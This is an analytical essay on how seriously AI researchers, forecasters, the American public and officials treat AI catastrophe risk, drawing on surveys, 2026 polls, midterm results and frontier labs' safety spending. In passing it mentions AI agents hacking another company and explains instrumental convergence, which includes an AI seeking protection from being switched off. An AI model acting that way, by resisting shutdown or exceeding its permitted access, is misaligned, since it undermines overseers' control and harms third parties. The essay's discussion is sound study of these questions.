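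The format of the answer can matter even more. AI Impacts describes an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their answer as "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents had such tiny numbers in mind, because someone who believed the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole percentage would enter 0 or 1, and many researchers entered 10 or more. It also knows of only one study that has found this effect. This argument reasonably supports the claim that many researchers think the risk is substantial, but it gives little reason to trust the difference between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts itself asks readers to treat the numbers as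 rough guesses.

A similar percentage can also refer to a much smaller disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a structured method for collecting expert judgements, with 272 people who know about AI's harms. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, apparently describing this study, reports a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless developers and governments add safeguards. "Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which a single hurricane can cause. One can therefore infer almost nothing from this 10% about whether the same experts would give a 10% chance to the end of humanity.

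### Who answers it

At a public event at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of between 40% and 60% before the event, compared with 5% among the researchers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the organisers added the word "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later. But people who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be unusually worried about it, which probably explains much of the gap.

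AI Impacts might have the same problem in a milder form. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. AI Impacts has a good reply to part of this. Its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so people with a special interest in AI risk can't have produced that median by themselves.

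This check doesn't reach researchers who ignore every message about the future of AI because they think the subject is silly. There could be many of them among the 85% who didn't reply in 2023, or the 90% in 2024. But people who had done their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond in 2023, and those who did respond gave higher estimates of risk, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the overall estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. That would make the surveys' dates for advanced AI earlier, but its effect on their estimates of risk is harder to guess.

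The 2024 sample probably also underrepresents staff at the frontier developers, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its sample from. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are overrepresented. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but not how common that worry is.

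The estimates look far less comparable once the outcome and deadline stand beside them:

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | None | 10% |
| Audience at Harvard, before the event | The same, with "unimpeded" added | None | About 50% |
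| Delphi experts, as NDTV reports | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, without more safeguards | Five years | 10% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

### Believing 10% and working on something else

If half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of something like extinction, it's natural to ask why most of them work on other things. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thought the 2023 answers looked contradictory, because he would feel "extreme" concern about a 10% chance of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that even a 5% chance would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field immediately, and that people lose sight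 of this when they trade such numbers at parties.

The 2024 answers show a mismatch. Portfolio reports that 46% of researchers thought powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 43% thought the same of AI that causes a catastrophe. So some of the 51% who gave a 10% chance or more don't seem to think the danger deserves even substantial concern. A few of them may expect the danger to come after those thirty years, but that can't explain much of the mismatch, because the median researcher gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

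But a person's job is a bad test of how seriously they take AI risk. A heart surgeon can take pandemics seriously without becoming a virologist. A researcher who works on medical imaging may know nothing useful about alignment, and may reasonably think that her work has no effect on the risk. It is a better test for someone who makes frontier models more capable, since he may be adding to the danger he describes. Even he may believe that a less careful person would take his place, which is a convenient excuse but sometimes true.

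Many researchers also think human-level AI is worth the risk. In 2023, 68% expected good outcomes from it to be more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. They may have weighed the risk and accepted it. Whether they should accept it on everyone else's behalf is a separate question from whether they took it seriously.

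In 2024, 72% of the AI researchers surveyed wanted more or much more AI safety research. They disagreed about the pace of development. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. Most respondents would give up nothing if there were more safety research, and some might even receive the funding. If development slowed, they could lose grants, jobs and the chance to achieve results they have worked towards for years. Self-interest may explain why fewer of them support a slower pace, although some may think that slowing down would fail or do harm. Either way, support for more safety research is weak evidence that researchers would make sacrifices for safety.

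The gap is even wider when researchers name their own worries. O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 of them an open question, and Portfolio reports that only 3% gave existential risk as their main concern. AI Impacts points out that this survey had a response rate of 4% and seems to have excluded a fifth of the completed answers. AI Impacts is a rival with an interest in criticizing the survey, but these are real weaknesses. The two surveys can still both be right, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may worry more about false information, which 83% of the 2024 respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Researchers seem much more likely to believe there is a risk of extinction than to treat it as their priority.

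AI experts may disagree about existential risk because many of them haven't studied it. Severin Field surveyed experts in 2025 to find out why they disagree. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as money, computing power and protection from being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. It is one of the main reasons for thinking that an AI could become dangerous without anyone giving it a dangerous goal.

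Intelligibberish infers that most researchers haven't engaged with the arguments. That may well be true of many, but people can know an idea without knowing its name. Ignorance also doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement, because in the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had thought less about them.

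These surveys are too old to show how researchers reacted to the AI incidents of 2026. A small poll by the news site Cybernews is recent enough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and that nearly 40% wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which may describe the same poll, puts the share who would slow or stop this work at more than half. 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI could become a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Even with a random sample of 103, a result of 40% could easily be ten points off, so the poll can't show that support for slowing down has grown since December 2024, when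 34% preferred a slower pace in answer to a different question.

### What the low forecasts can prove

Researchers know how AI works, but few have a record of accurate prediction. Superforecasters do, and their estimates are much lower. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, got the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate from a tournament it ran in 2022. Superforecasters and experts on various dangers tried to persuade one another during the tournament, but at the end the AI experts' estimate was still about eight times as high.

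The superforecasters' record gives their low estimate some weight, especially against people who treat a P(doom) of 50% as obvious. But they earned that record on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, such as elections and prices. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and nobody can score this forecast before 2100, so it doesn't establish that the danger is small or that people already worry enough.

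Superforecasters' low estimates don't seem to come only from expecting slow progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median dates of 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The experts gave a median 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

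Even these dates may be too late. In another 2026 report, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a serious reason to doubt any forecast that relies on having decades to prepare. It is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because someone who misjudges when advanced AI will arrive can still be right about its effects. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, gives extinction a 0.38% chance, and thinks only AGI could cause it. If she becomes certain that AGI will arrive and changes nothing else, her extinction estimate rises to just 0.48%. To reach 5%, she would also have to become less confident that people can keep AGI under control. An earlier arrival might well make her less confident, because it would leave less time for safety research and new laws.

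A low forecast of catastrophe may also assume that the disputed precautions will be taken. One reader of Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to restrict AI. If they do, their optimism is not an argument against restrictions, just as a low forecast of road deaths is not an argument for abolishing speed limits.

A risk can be serious even if its estimated probability is low. The panel's more recent question about catastrophe concerned the death of at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, introduces that work by saying that AI probably won't kill us all but that the odds are still worryingly high. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% can support anything from inaction to a ban, depending on the standard used to judge it, so it can't show by itself that present concern is sufficient.

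## Surveys of the public and of officials

Most Americans now tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but almost none name AI when asked what decided their vote. Someone could therefore use the polls to argue either that people take the risk seriously or that they ignore it.

### Four polls in one month

Four polls of American adults came out in September 2026, when AI was in the news because OpenAI's agents had hacked another company and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a survey that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports YouGov's survey for CBS, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports an Ipsos survey for Reuters. Quinnipiac University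 Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was the last to appear.

| Poll | When and whom | Danger | Pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults online, ±2.2 points | 63% see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 48% would pause, 31% would continue |
| YouGov for CBS | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults, ±2.5 points | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Slow down; very few would stop completely |
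| Ipsos for Reuters | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults online, ±3 points | 73% worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 55% call a slowdown good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, adults nationwide | 73% are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 47% would slow down, 30% would stop until safety can be evaluated |

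The two results of 73% come from different questions. Someone who fears only job losses or online fraud could worry that AI companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm. Only the Quinnipiac and Public First questions were about the survival of humanity.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". But people can worry about a disaster they think very unlikely, as many parents worry about house fires. The combined 73% therefore doesn't measure how many Americans expect a catastrophe, or even how many give it a substantial probability.

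Public First asked people how large the risk was, which came closer to measuring what they believe. Of those surveyed, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. "Moderate" might mean 2% to one respondent and 40% to another. "Almost certain" is clearer, and implies a probability far above the 10% that the median AI researcher gave in December 2024. But the question seems to have been whether AI would eventually destroy humanity, so some of the 17% may have been thinking of the distant future.

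Many people who worry about AI worry more about misuse than about losing control of it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. YouGov's respondents also worried more about misuse. Misuse can cause an AI catastrophe too, but people who worry about it may support different precautions. Rules on who may use the most capable models, for example, might satisfy them without doing anything about alignment.

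### Stopping, pausing and slowing down

The share of Americans who would halt AI development is nearly half, just under a third or very small, depending on the poll. Opinion can't have changed that much within a few weeks, so the wording must explain most of the difference. Public First asked people whether AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Anyone who wanted to slow down apparently had to pick one of these or neither. Quinnipiac offered four options, and the largest group chose to slow down. Its option to stop also applied only until the systems' safety could be evaluated, which is much easier to accept than stopping AI "completely".

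Campaigners for a halt and lobbyists against one can therefore each cite a September poll. The polls consistently support the weaker claim that far more Americans want AI to develop more slowly than want it to keep its present pace. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% chose slowing or stopping development. In the Ipsos poll, people who thought a slowdown would be good outnumbered those who thought it would be bad by four to one, although about a third gave no opinion.

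Support for a slowdown is harder to interpret when competition with China is considered. When Ipsos made people choose, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. But most of YouGov's respondents wanted to slow down and also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both would be possible if China also slowed down, or if the American lead were large enough for the United States to slow down and stay ahead. Otherwise, the government would have to give up one of these goals, and these answers don't show which one the public would give up.

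In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% would not. People who already want AI to slow down give up nothing by agreeing, although the question seems to present slower development as a drawback.

A harder question would ask whether people would accept safety measures if they meant a tax of $850 a year, roughly 1% of GDP per American, or a delay of several years in new medical treatments. YouGov's respondents had some hope that AI would help to discover such treatments. Support for safety measures would almost certainly fall if people had to make such sacrifices, but none of the results above shows how far.

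Many of the opinions also seem weakly held. Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, while the other half weren't sure or didn't answer. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 34% expected more good, and 13% had no opinion. The questions differ, but the results suggest that many people without a firm view on AI will still give an opinion when a pollster presses for one.

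September's news doesn't explain the pessimism, though. Quinnipiac's figures on harm and good had barely changed since March. Ipsos's 39% was the highest since it began asking in March, but only three points above August's figure, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Liberals and conservatives since 2023

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, the share barely changed, from 45% to 44%, while AI became much more capable.

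Politics probably explains part of the difference between the two groups, since news about the technology alone would probably have changed views in both, though perhaps not equally. President Trump promotes the AI industry and dismisses the warnings, which gives his supporters a reason to discount them and his opponents a reason to believe them.

Liberals may also have turned against AI in general. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who are extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year, and that Democrats accounted for much of the increase. People who dislike the AI industry for its electricity use may be more likely to tell pollsters that AI could end the world.

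Some of the gap between Democrats and Republicans may not be specific to AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did in Gallup's pre-election survey. This isn't surprising when a Republican is president.

The parties are still closer on AI than YouGov's figures might suggest. In Public First's poll, 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. Support for a pause was 58% among Harris voters and 44% among Trump voters. CBS found that views on AI didn't closely follow age or party, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways too. A safety law could therefore win support from both parties' voters, as long as the gap doesn't keep growing.

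### What decided votes

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a better test of how much AI matters to voters than any question about worry. For its exit poll, CBS interviewed thousands of voters at polling places on election day and in the weeks before. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, were a major factor for over half of voters.

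That result is weak evidence of high salience, because voters could call any number of issues a major factor. About nine in ten called corruption a major factor, and about as many said so of the cost of living, according to CBS News's (2026) overview of the exit poll. When voters had to pick one top issue from a list, they most often picked the economy, followed by the state of democracy. Majorities of women, young voters and Latinos called the cost of living crucial to their vote, according to CBS News's (2026) analysis of how the Democrats won.

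A post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, produced a much lower figure for AI. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, as saying that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes. His figure would be weak evidence on its own, because he was speaking at a public webinar and a Republican pollster may prefer to think that AI didn't matter in an election where opposition to data centres seems to have helped Democrats.

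But Gallup found much the same with a question that doesn't mention AI. Each month it asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. For the July survey, Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,200 adults, who could name more than one problem. Under half a per cent, at most about five people, gave an answer classed as "advancement of computers/technology". The category covers all technology, so even fewer may have meant AI. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which tracks the answers over time, lists the figure as 1% in August, September and October. In October, 26% named the government and 17% inflation.

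These measures probably understate how much people care about AI risk. Gallup asks about the country's problems *today*, so someone who expects a catastrophe in 2040 could still name inflation. In July the environment, including climate change, also got just 1%. Votes are an even worse measure, because an issue can decide a vote only if the candidates disagree about it.

A low rank in a poll does not mean that the government neglects a danger. Only 1% of Gallup's respondents named terrorism in July, and fewer than 0.5% named a lack of military defence, yet the United States spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its armed forces. People may not name these dangers partly because the government is already dealing with them. That explanation fits AI poorly, since Ipsos found that most Americans want federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards and lack confidence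 in companies' ability to regulate themselves.

Gallup's 1% is still hard to reconcile with the 17% who told Public First that the destruction of humanity was almost certain. Some of the 17% may think the disaster is far off or that nothing they do will prevent it. Others may have chosen the strongest answer just to show that they dislike AI. Pollsters could separate these groups by asking the same people when they expect the disaster and what they would give up to avoid it.

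### Why data centres are a poor measure of fear

The exit-poll result is an even less reliable guide to fear of catastrophe because it concerned data centres. Voters who think AI might kill everyone and voters who object to the noise of a data centre being built next door would both call data centres a major factor. The second group seems to be far larger.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of a representative sample of 1,000 adults. It found that 65% opposed the construction of data centres in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned harm to the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. One of them wanted AI "proven safe" before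 anyone deployed it on a massive scale, which is close to Russell's demand for proof before release. But distrust of AI also includes objections to job losses, surveillance and rich executives, so the share who had a catastrophe in mind was probably well below 13%.

The ballot measures have the same problem. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests. The measures included a ban on building data centres in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine, but one in Kansas prohibited a type of battery storage. The votes are still among the few signs that the public will accept a cost to restrict AI. In an earlier CBS poll, more people thought a data centre would be good for local tax revenue than thought it would be bad, so some people who voted against construction may have knowingly given up revenue. Their votes mainly protected their own neighbourhoods. A company that can't build in one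 county can try the next, and AI development will slow down only if so many places refuse that computing power becomes scarce.

Cygnal's respondents did want action against the industry. Asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. People don't expect health insurers to cause a catastrophe, so this looks more like ordinary anger at powerful companies than fear of one. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Public First's poll, 26% thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are doing it as marketing, though about half thought they meant it.

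Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, gave another explanation at the same webinar as Buchanan. He said the voters he heard felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", and weren't angry about any one thing that AI was doing.

### Other countries

American polls don't represent opinion in the rest of the world. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which optimism about AI outweighed concern overall, although people in Western countries expressed high levels of worry. If the difference is real, governments outside the West may face less pressure from their citizens to slow AI down, and any worldwide agreement would need some of those governments to take part.

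Many AI researchers are optimistic about AI and also fear a catastrophe. People in the 37 countries may hold the same mix of views, or may not have thought about extinction at all, and their answers to a question about optimism don't show which.

Evidence about salience outside the United States is scarcer and older. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries about their country's biggest problem. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that the economy came first worldwide, while politics came first in the United States and only eight other countries. The interviews predate the AI incidents of 2026, but the monthly American figures changed so little after those incidents that a large change elsewhere would be surprising.

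### What officials can infer from the polls

These polls were of the public, so they don't show what legislators, ministers or mayors believe about AI risk. Officials are also hard to survey well, because a national legislature has only a few hundred members, staff may fill in the form, and politicians have reasons to give a pollster the same answer they give in public. Public polls can't test Bengio's fear that many decision-makers know of the danger without making it a priority, though he may be right.

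According to Talking Points Memo, many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted data centre construction as the 2026 election approached, even though Trump strongly supported it. Many Democrats made opposition to it an important theme, and CBS names Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, among those who put it at the centre of their campaigns. Talking Points Memo also reports that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. Candidates in both parties evidently thought the issue might win votes, but this correlation doesn't prove that it did, since people sometimes adopt the opinions of candidates they already like.

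The Straits Times noted in September that both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon had called for federal action on AI, and that little had come of it. A legislator loses very little by ignoring a subject that decides about 1% of votes. She would also risk little with voters by acting, because only 9% of Americans oppose independent safety standards. Public opinion therefore allows officials to act but doesn't force them to, which leaves more of the decision to party leaders, company lobbyists and the officials' own judgement.

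The researchers in Talking Points Memo think Democrats now have an electoral reason to take up AI regulation in the new Congress. They may be right, but the voters behind that reason mostly complained about water, noise and electricity bills. Congress could satisfy them with rules on where companies may build data centers and who pays for the power, and leave the risk of catastrophe almost unchanged.

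## Records of money, staff, research and rules

Records of what people give up to reduce AI risk don't depend on how a pollster words a question. But they are incomplete, because much of the relevant money and computing power is now held by companies that publish little about how they use it.

### Computing power

A frontier developer can use its chips to serve customers, to build more capable models or to make models safer. Chip time used for one purpose is unavailable for the others, so computing power is a good measure of what a developer gives up for safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, is a rare report from a developer on how it divides its chips. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in one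 week of July went to safety work. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself.

The 6% is a share of research computing, which leaves out the chips that serve customers. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* missed this distinction when it reported that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". The share of all computing is smaller, and can be roughly estimated from Anthropic's accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. At least $5.93 billion of that, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use. If the July week was typical, safety work got about 4% of all Anthropic's computing power, worth roughly $360 million over the six months. That is about 2% of the company's revenue in the same period, not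 counting the salaries of its safety researchers.

Spending on safety can rise sharply while its share of the budget stays the same. Training, research and internal use cost Anthropic at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and five times as much a year later. If safety had received 6% both times, its computing would have grown from about $70 million to $360 million. The company could truthfully have announced that it had multiplied its safety computing by five. But everything else in the research budget would also have grown fivefold, from $1.1 billion to $5.6 billion, and safety research would have had five times as much new capability to keep up with.

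"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper in *Science*, called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, more than five times Anthropic's share. The comparison is loose because that third was a share of money and included work on ethical use.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how much faster an AI developer might learn about safety if it gave safety research a larger share of its computing power. Gan assumed that the developer starts with 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers, and cited Anthropic's July figure beside this split. In the model, half of what the developer learns about safety comes from sources that need no dedicated computing, such as watching its released models. The other half grows with the square root of safety's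 share. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Even so, in the model, the chance of losing control of AI falls from 75% to 58% if customers give up enough computing to raise the share used for safety to 14.8%. It falls to 51% if the developer does most of the extra safety work early, when AI systems are weaker. Either way, customers lose about two months' worth of services over 18 months.

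Gan built the effectiveness of safety research into the model, so these numbers aren't evidence that it works so well. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the value of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. Anyone who doubts that a pause would have that effect should also doubt the 58% and the 51%.

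### Grants and data centres

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) puts the AI safety grants of Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, at $46 million in 2023. Anthropic's safety computing in the first half of 2026 would have cost nearly eight times as much. The grants are three years older and come from one funder, so the comparison can't show how fast philanthropy has grown, but it suggests that companies now pay for a large part of safety research. Researchers whose employer sells a model may find it harder to publish reasons not to release it.

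The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has pledged far more. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical ways for society to withstand the harms of AI. It gave no deadline and did not say how it would split the money. If most of it goes to medicine, the foundation could keep its pledge in full and add little to AI safety.

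Campaigners often compare figures like these with the cost of data centres, which exaggerates the neglect. Open Philanthropy's $46 million is 0.006% of the roughly $725 billion of capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026, by the Financial Times' count after first-quarter results. But the $725 billion also pays for ordinary cloud services, online shops and social networks. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the industry, estimates that the leading frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

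A more useful comparison starts from generous assumptions. Suppose that half of the $725 billion bought computing power for frontier developers, that they used two-thirds of it for research, as Anthropic does, and that 6% of that research computing went to safety. Safety computing would then be worth about $14 billion a year, or 0.05% of American GDP. The true figure is probably lower, since nobody has shown that other developers match Anthropic's share. The estimate leaves out salaries and data centres that other companies build, so it isn't a strict ceiling. But an error of a few billion dollars would hardly matter when the yardstick is 1% of GDP, or about $290 billion.

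### People and papers

80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI. That makes the whole field about as large as one company, Anthropic, which had around 5,300 staff at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. Some people are included in both counts. Neither count separates people who study how a model might deceive its developers from people who write rules on chatbot manners, though only the first group is obviously working to prevent catastrophe.

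Higher pay also draws experts out of universities. Hashim noted in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (June 2026) that three economists who study advanced AI had left academic jobs for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One was Charles Jones, whose model is the source of the spending levels used here. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor of economics, politics or philosophy. These moves may increase the number of people working on AI risk and give them better information. They also leave fewer experts who can criticise the companies without criticising an employer, a loss that a head count doesn't measure.

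Publication counts are even weaker evidence. The estimate that 1–3% of AI papers concern safety dates from 2023 or earlier, and that share can fall even as safety research grows, if other AI research grows faster. Counting papers also gives a short workshop paper the same weight as a result that changes how developers train their models. As frontier developers publish less, the count misses more of the safety research done on the most capable systems.

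### What counts as safety work

Teaching a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and a better product. Soni reported that Anthropic counted computing that advanced both aims equally as capability work, so its 6% figure for safety is conservative. Another company could report a much higher share by counting the same kind of work as safety.

Tomei and colleagues want companies to disclose each quarter how much computing they use for safety, for serving users and for each stage of training. Their own description of the stages shows that these categories are hard to separate. In post-training, which follows a model's main training, developers reward good answers, look for dangerous behaviour and teach the model to use software tools. The same stage therefore includes both safety checks and tool training that makes the model more useful and potentially more dangerous.

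In Gan's model, this overlap matters more than almost anything else a regulator might not know about safety research. The chance of catastrophe is at most about one percentage point higher under a regulator who fixes safety's share in advance than under one who knows exactly how the research works, but the gap grows to 7 to 11 points if safety work also speeds up capability.

Measuring safety work by computing power can also understate it, because some of it relies on people thinking rather than on chips. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic admitted this, and that AI companies have no standard method for such measurements. The measure would overstate the safety work of a company that ran thousands of useless automated tests.

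In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every company log all its chip time by purpose and then publish the totals. In their example, an agreement to slow down cuts capability research from 66% of a company's computing to 20% and gives 51% to customers. They think simple logs would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. An audit that accurate could confirm a cut from 66% to 20%, but if the error is six points of total computing, it couldn't tell a company that uses 4% for safety from one that uses 8%.

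For now, outsiders mostly rely on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes company releases on how far AI is automating AI research as "patchy" and voluntary. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus, for example, devoted roughly 80 of 261 pages to risk factors and warned investors that advanced AI could present "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the company did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research. That figure would be useful because, as the company told investors, safety research competes with model development for chips, money and skilled people.

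Commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for leaving out safety spending. Tomei and colleagues point out that drug companies tell investors what share of revenue they spend on research without giving away their formulas. A single annual figure for safety spending would reveal much less to a competitor than the details of how a model was trained.

### Promises and conduct

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power in 2023, when it pledged 20% to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. If its computing power doubled every year, it would have 16 times as much at the end, and 20% of the 2023 amount would be little more than 1% of the new total. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while the share of its computing power used for safety shrank. It disbanded the team working on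 alignment in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said on leaving that it had struggled to get computing power.

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, as Semafor reported at the time, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change is partly defensible, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful competitors. But it also allows Anthropic to find a danger, lack the safeguards for it and carry on, and the company will be most tempted to do so when its competitors are closest.

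The new policy depends heavily on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic makes its own case that its models are safe enough. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the part of the February report about AI that automates AI research, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also faulted the argument for overlooking a plausible danger, that AI could greatly speed up research before it automates all of it. The review suggests that outside scrutiny can find real faults in a company's safety case, but it doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

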